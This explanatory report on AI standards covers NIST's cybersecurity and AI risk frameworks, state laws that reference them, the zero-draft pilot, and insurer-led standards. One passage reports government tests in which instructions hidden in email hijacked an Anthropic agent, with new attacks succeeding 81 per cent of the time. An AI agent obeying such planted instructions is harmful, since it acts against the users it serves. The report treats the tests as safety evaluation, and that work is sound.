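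They could also lengthen the comment stage. Committees already struggle to answer every comment on a contested draft such as EN 18286. If a company can generate thousands of plausible objections at almost no cost, it can delay a standard it dislikes without winning a vote.

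## NIST: voluntary AI frameworks and drafts written by staff

NIST's staff can publish a document without a vote, whereas national bodies can vote down an ISO/IEC draft. NIST can therefore meet a deadline set by a president or Congress, as it did with its Cybersecurity Framework, which became the model for its work on AI.

### One year for the Cybersecurity Framework

On 12 February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. NIST had 240 days to publish a preliminary version and a year to publish the final one. It held five workshops and released the preliminary version in October, 12 days late after a government shutdown. It published the final framework on time, on 12 February 2014.

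NIST met the date largely because it wrote hardly any new requirements. The framework lists 98 outcomes under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome under "protect" is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users and devices. Beside it, NIST listed the parts of existing documents, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard on information security, that explain how to do this. A water company would rate how well it achieves each outcome, set targets, and plan how to close the gaps.

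This approach avoided disputes over detail like the one about passwords in EN 18031, because the framework doesn't specify whether a device may work without a password. NIST put subjects that weren't ready into a separate roadmap, and added one of them, supplier risk, to the framework in 2018.

The deadline probably affected the treatment of privacy. The preliminary version had a detailed appendix on privacy protection, which companies criticised as too prescriptive. NIST had two months between the end of the comment period and the deadline, and it replaced the appendix with a short general section.

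### Wide use, little evidence on breaches

The market research firm Gartner estimated that 30 per cent of US organisations used the framework in 2015. A 2016 survey of 338 US security professionals by Tenable, which sells security software, put the figure at 29 per cent. Both figures are uncertain, because the framework has no certificate and a company can claim to use it after doing very little. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the responsible agencies had determined the level of adoption in only three of 16 infrastructure sectors.

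The framework had been in voluntary use for more than three years when President Trump ordered federal agencies in May 2017 to manage their cyber risks with it, so its users could have reported serious faults before anyone had to follow it. In 2018 Ohio gave companies that follow it, or certain other frameworks, a legal defence if someone sues them over a data breach.

There is little evidence that the framework reduced breaches. Federal agencies reported about 35,000 security incidents in the 2017 fiscal year, when the order took effect, and about 32,000 in 2023. The fall is small, and the count depends on how many incidents agencies notice, which should rise if they follow the framework's advice on detection. Companies that adopt a framework voluntarily probably care more about security than others, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the framework's effect.

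### The AI Risk Management Framework and its profile

In a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, Congress gave NIST two years to write a similar framework for AI. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks late. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write the generative AI profile, a supplement on systems that produce text or images, and NIST published it on the last day.

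| | Cybersecurity Framework | AI Risk Management Framework | Generative AI profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Order, February 2013 | Request for information, July 2021 | Order, October 2023 |
| Published | February 2014 | January 2023 | July 2024 |
| Time taken | 12 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Public versions before the final text | One preliminary version | A concept paper and two drafts | One draft |
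| Public input | Five workshops and a 45-day comment period | About 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations | About five weeks of comments on the draft |

The AI framework has 72 outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a company that makes software to rank job applicants would assign responsibility for the software's risks, work out whom a bad ranking could harm, test the rankings for bias and decide what to do about the results. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework doesn't set a limit on acceptable bias. It also refers far less to detailed technical standards than the Cybersecurity Framework did, mainly because few existed for AI. This left companies with less guidance on how to carry out each step.

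The profile is more specific. It describes 12 risks, including "confabulation", which is confident but false output from a model, and suggests just over 200 actions, such as checking the sources cited in a model's output. In May 2024 the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on Draft Documents Responsive to NIST's Assignments* (2024) invited comments on the draft profile and other drafts written under the same order. The draft profile contained more than 400 actions. NIST halved the list in less than three months and published no second draft, so outsiders could not comment on the cuts.

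NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but had written almost all of it before that release. The framework's Generative AI Profile, which properly addressed systems like ChatGPT, followed 18 months later. NIST saved time by adding the profile without reopening the framework.

### How state laws use the frameworks

There are few reliable figures on how many companies use the AI framework, but legislators in Colorado and Texas have given companies a legal reason to use it. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that discover and correct a violation and follow either the AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it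 substantially complies with the generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect US courts to look to NIST's AI framework rather than ISO/IEC 42001 when they decide whether a company took reasonable care with AI. In cybersecurity, courts already prefer NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to ISO/IEC 27001, apparently because NIST's framework is free and comes from a government body. So free access probably helped adoption as well as scrutiny.

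The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. This keeps an old text from becoming fixed in law, but it also lets NIST staff change what counts as a defence in Texas without a vote there. Both states limit the problem by accepting other frameworks.

### Zero drafts

NIST's frameworks describe what organisations should consider, but buyers and regulators also want standards detailed enough to check compliance against. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot in which its staff write a "zero draft", a complete first draft based on public input, and submit it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST's reasons are that people who need AI standards want them quickly, and that many people with relevant expertise have never taken part in writing one.

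NIST proposed four topics and chose two: documentation of AI datasets and models, and methods for testing AI. The other two were techniques such as watermarks for reducing the risks of synthetic content, and a common vocabulary for the parts of an AI system.

| Step | Documentation | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | September 2025 | July 2025 |
| First full draft | July 2026 | Not published by the end of July 2026 |
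| Comments on the full draft | Until 16 September 2026 | None yet |
| Submission to a standards body | Planned after the final revision | Planned |

The first draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), gives templates for describing a dataset or model to the public. The maker of the hiring software would fill in set fields about its training data and model, and a customer could compare the answers with another supplier's. The draft already distinguishes requirements from recommendations as ISO and IEC do, so that a committee need not rewrite it.

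Staff got this far by narrowing the draft's scope. It covers a model's structure and parameters, but not the filters that check its output or the screen on which a recruiter sees the ranking. NIST considered the documentation of whole systems too immature to standardise. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, found several research frameworks for it and argued that many of the most serious risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business group, praised the outline's model template for giving relevant information without over-specifying the format.

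Nobody had taken up either text when comments on the first one closed in September 2026. The documentation draft goes first to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 accepts, the ordinary ISO/IEC procedure begins. If the procedure began early in 2027 and took the typical 24 to 36 months, the standard would appear about four to five years after the pilot started. NIST's 16 months of work before the first full draft would then have saved time only if it shortened SC 42's drafting by more than 16 months.

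The time saved is also uncertain because a zero draft can spare a committee the work of writing, but not disputes between members who want different things. NIST has no special power to settle those disputes. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) promised that NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor. The 2026 draft describes NIST as one voice among many, though one that expects to "contribute heavily".

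Zero drafts may do more for openness than for speed. They reduce the advantage that companies with a finished policy had in JTC 21, because everyone starts from a text that outsiders have already commented on. NIST keeps those comments on the public record and asked commenters to disclose any use of AI assistants, which could help it spot a flood of generated objections. But the first text shapes later versions, and staff decide which comments to accept. The NSA's hold over Dual EC shows how important it is that those staff can judge the advice they receive.

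### The Center and its work on agents

A separate part of NIST does much of the testing of new models. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, with about a dozen staff, $10 million and no regulatory powers, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president wants the government to call AI "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a cabinet secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights.

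Some of its most useful work concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent that reads a user's email may obey instructions hidden in a message. In January 2025 the institute reported tests of this kind of hijacking on an Anthropic model, using a public collection of attacks. The best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the best of the new attacks that staff designed for that model succeeded 81 per cent of the time. A standard that limited tests to a fixed list of existing attacks would have made the agent seem far safer than it was.

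In January 2026 the Center asked for information on securing agents, and in February it announced an initiative to encourage industry to write standards for them. Neither step set requirements. The Center is also working on guidance for testing the most capable models. According to NIST, a draft on "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

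In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, has argued that it creates a licensing system in practice. The Center has a role in the new framework. It already had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

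Its resources have not grown to match. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News 2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director has been standing in since.

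The Center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the Center's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, three senior officials are to move there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters expect the change to bring the Center more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear the White House could alter or withhold findings that embarrass the industry.

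While the reports stay private, outsiders cannot check which of these is happening. A bill to put the Center into law and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, the administration can rename the Center or change its task.

### What government authorship exposes

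NIST's frameworks face the same kind of pressure. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, six months after NIST published the profile the order required. The profile remained as guidance. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI framework, so NIST could drop a subject without a technical finding that its advice was wrong.

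Standards committees are political too, but their members could refuse such a change, while NIST only has to listen to objections. Critics can ignore a NIST document as long as it stays voluntary, which is a check on NIST. Each law that refers to a framework weakens that check, and federal agencies can already no longer ignore the Cybersecurity Framework.

Speed did little damage in these cases. NIST wrote both the Cybersecurity Framework and the profile quickly, but the most serious objections to its work are about who decides and what staff leave out. Its documents also require less of their users than EN 18286 does. NIST could write a list of things to consider in nine months, but that would probably not have been enough time to agree on how many errors a hiring system may make.

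### Standards that insurers revise every quarter

Trout and colleagues think even NIST is too slow for AI agents. They report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be eight times as long after a year. A standard must therefore change often or use vague terms such as "best practice", which give an auditor little to check.

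They propose that insurers should support faster standards, because insurers pay when an agent causes harm that their customers are liable for. One candidate is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025 and revises every quarter. Confabulation shows how it differs from the others:

| Document | What it asks about false statements | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nothing specific; the company defines its own checks | Every few years |
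| NIST's AI framework with the profile | Recommends ways to measure and reduce them | Every few years |
| AIUC-1 | Requires particular safeguards and passing scores in outside tests | Quarterly |

Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for the company that owns AIUC-1. They disclose this and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and more burdensome, and that it keeps changing.

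Their main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. UL later wrote UL 4600 for driverless vehicles. In 1995 UL investigated a device that cuts the power when a wire sparks. It introduced a standard for the device in late 1996, and the US electrical code added a requirement for it in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The device can account for only part of that fall, because the code mainly covers new wiring.

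The precedent supports the claim that private bodies can act early, but not that they can revise standards every quarter, because wires and sparks changed little between 1996 and 1999. UL could also test the device against a hazard that engineers understood, whereas a company testing an agent has to guess which attacks will come next.

An insurer's incentives are also limited to preventing losses that lead to claims. If hiring software unfairly rejects thousands of people who never learn why, few will sue, and the insurer has little financial reason to demand a better test. Trout and colleagues accept that the incentive depends on how well liability law works. They also warn that legislators could write a poor private standard into law too early.

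They do not propose replacing NIST. They think any standard insurers adopt should align with NIST's AI framework, since courts are likely to use it. A standard updated quarterly could then supply the tests that the framework leaves out. Customers would have to check the date on a supplier's certificate, because a year-old certificate would rest on requirements that had since changed several times.
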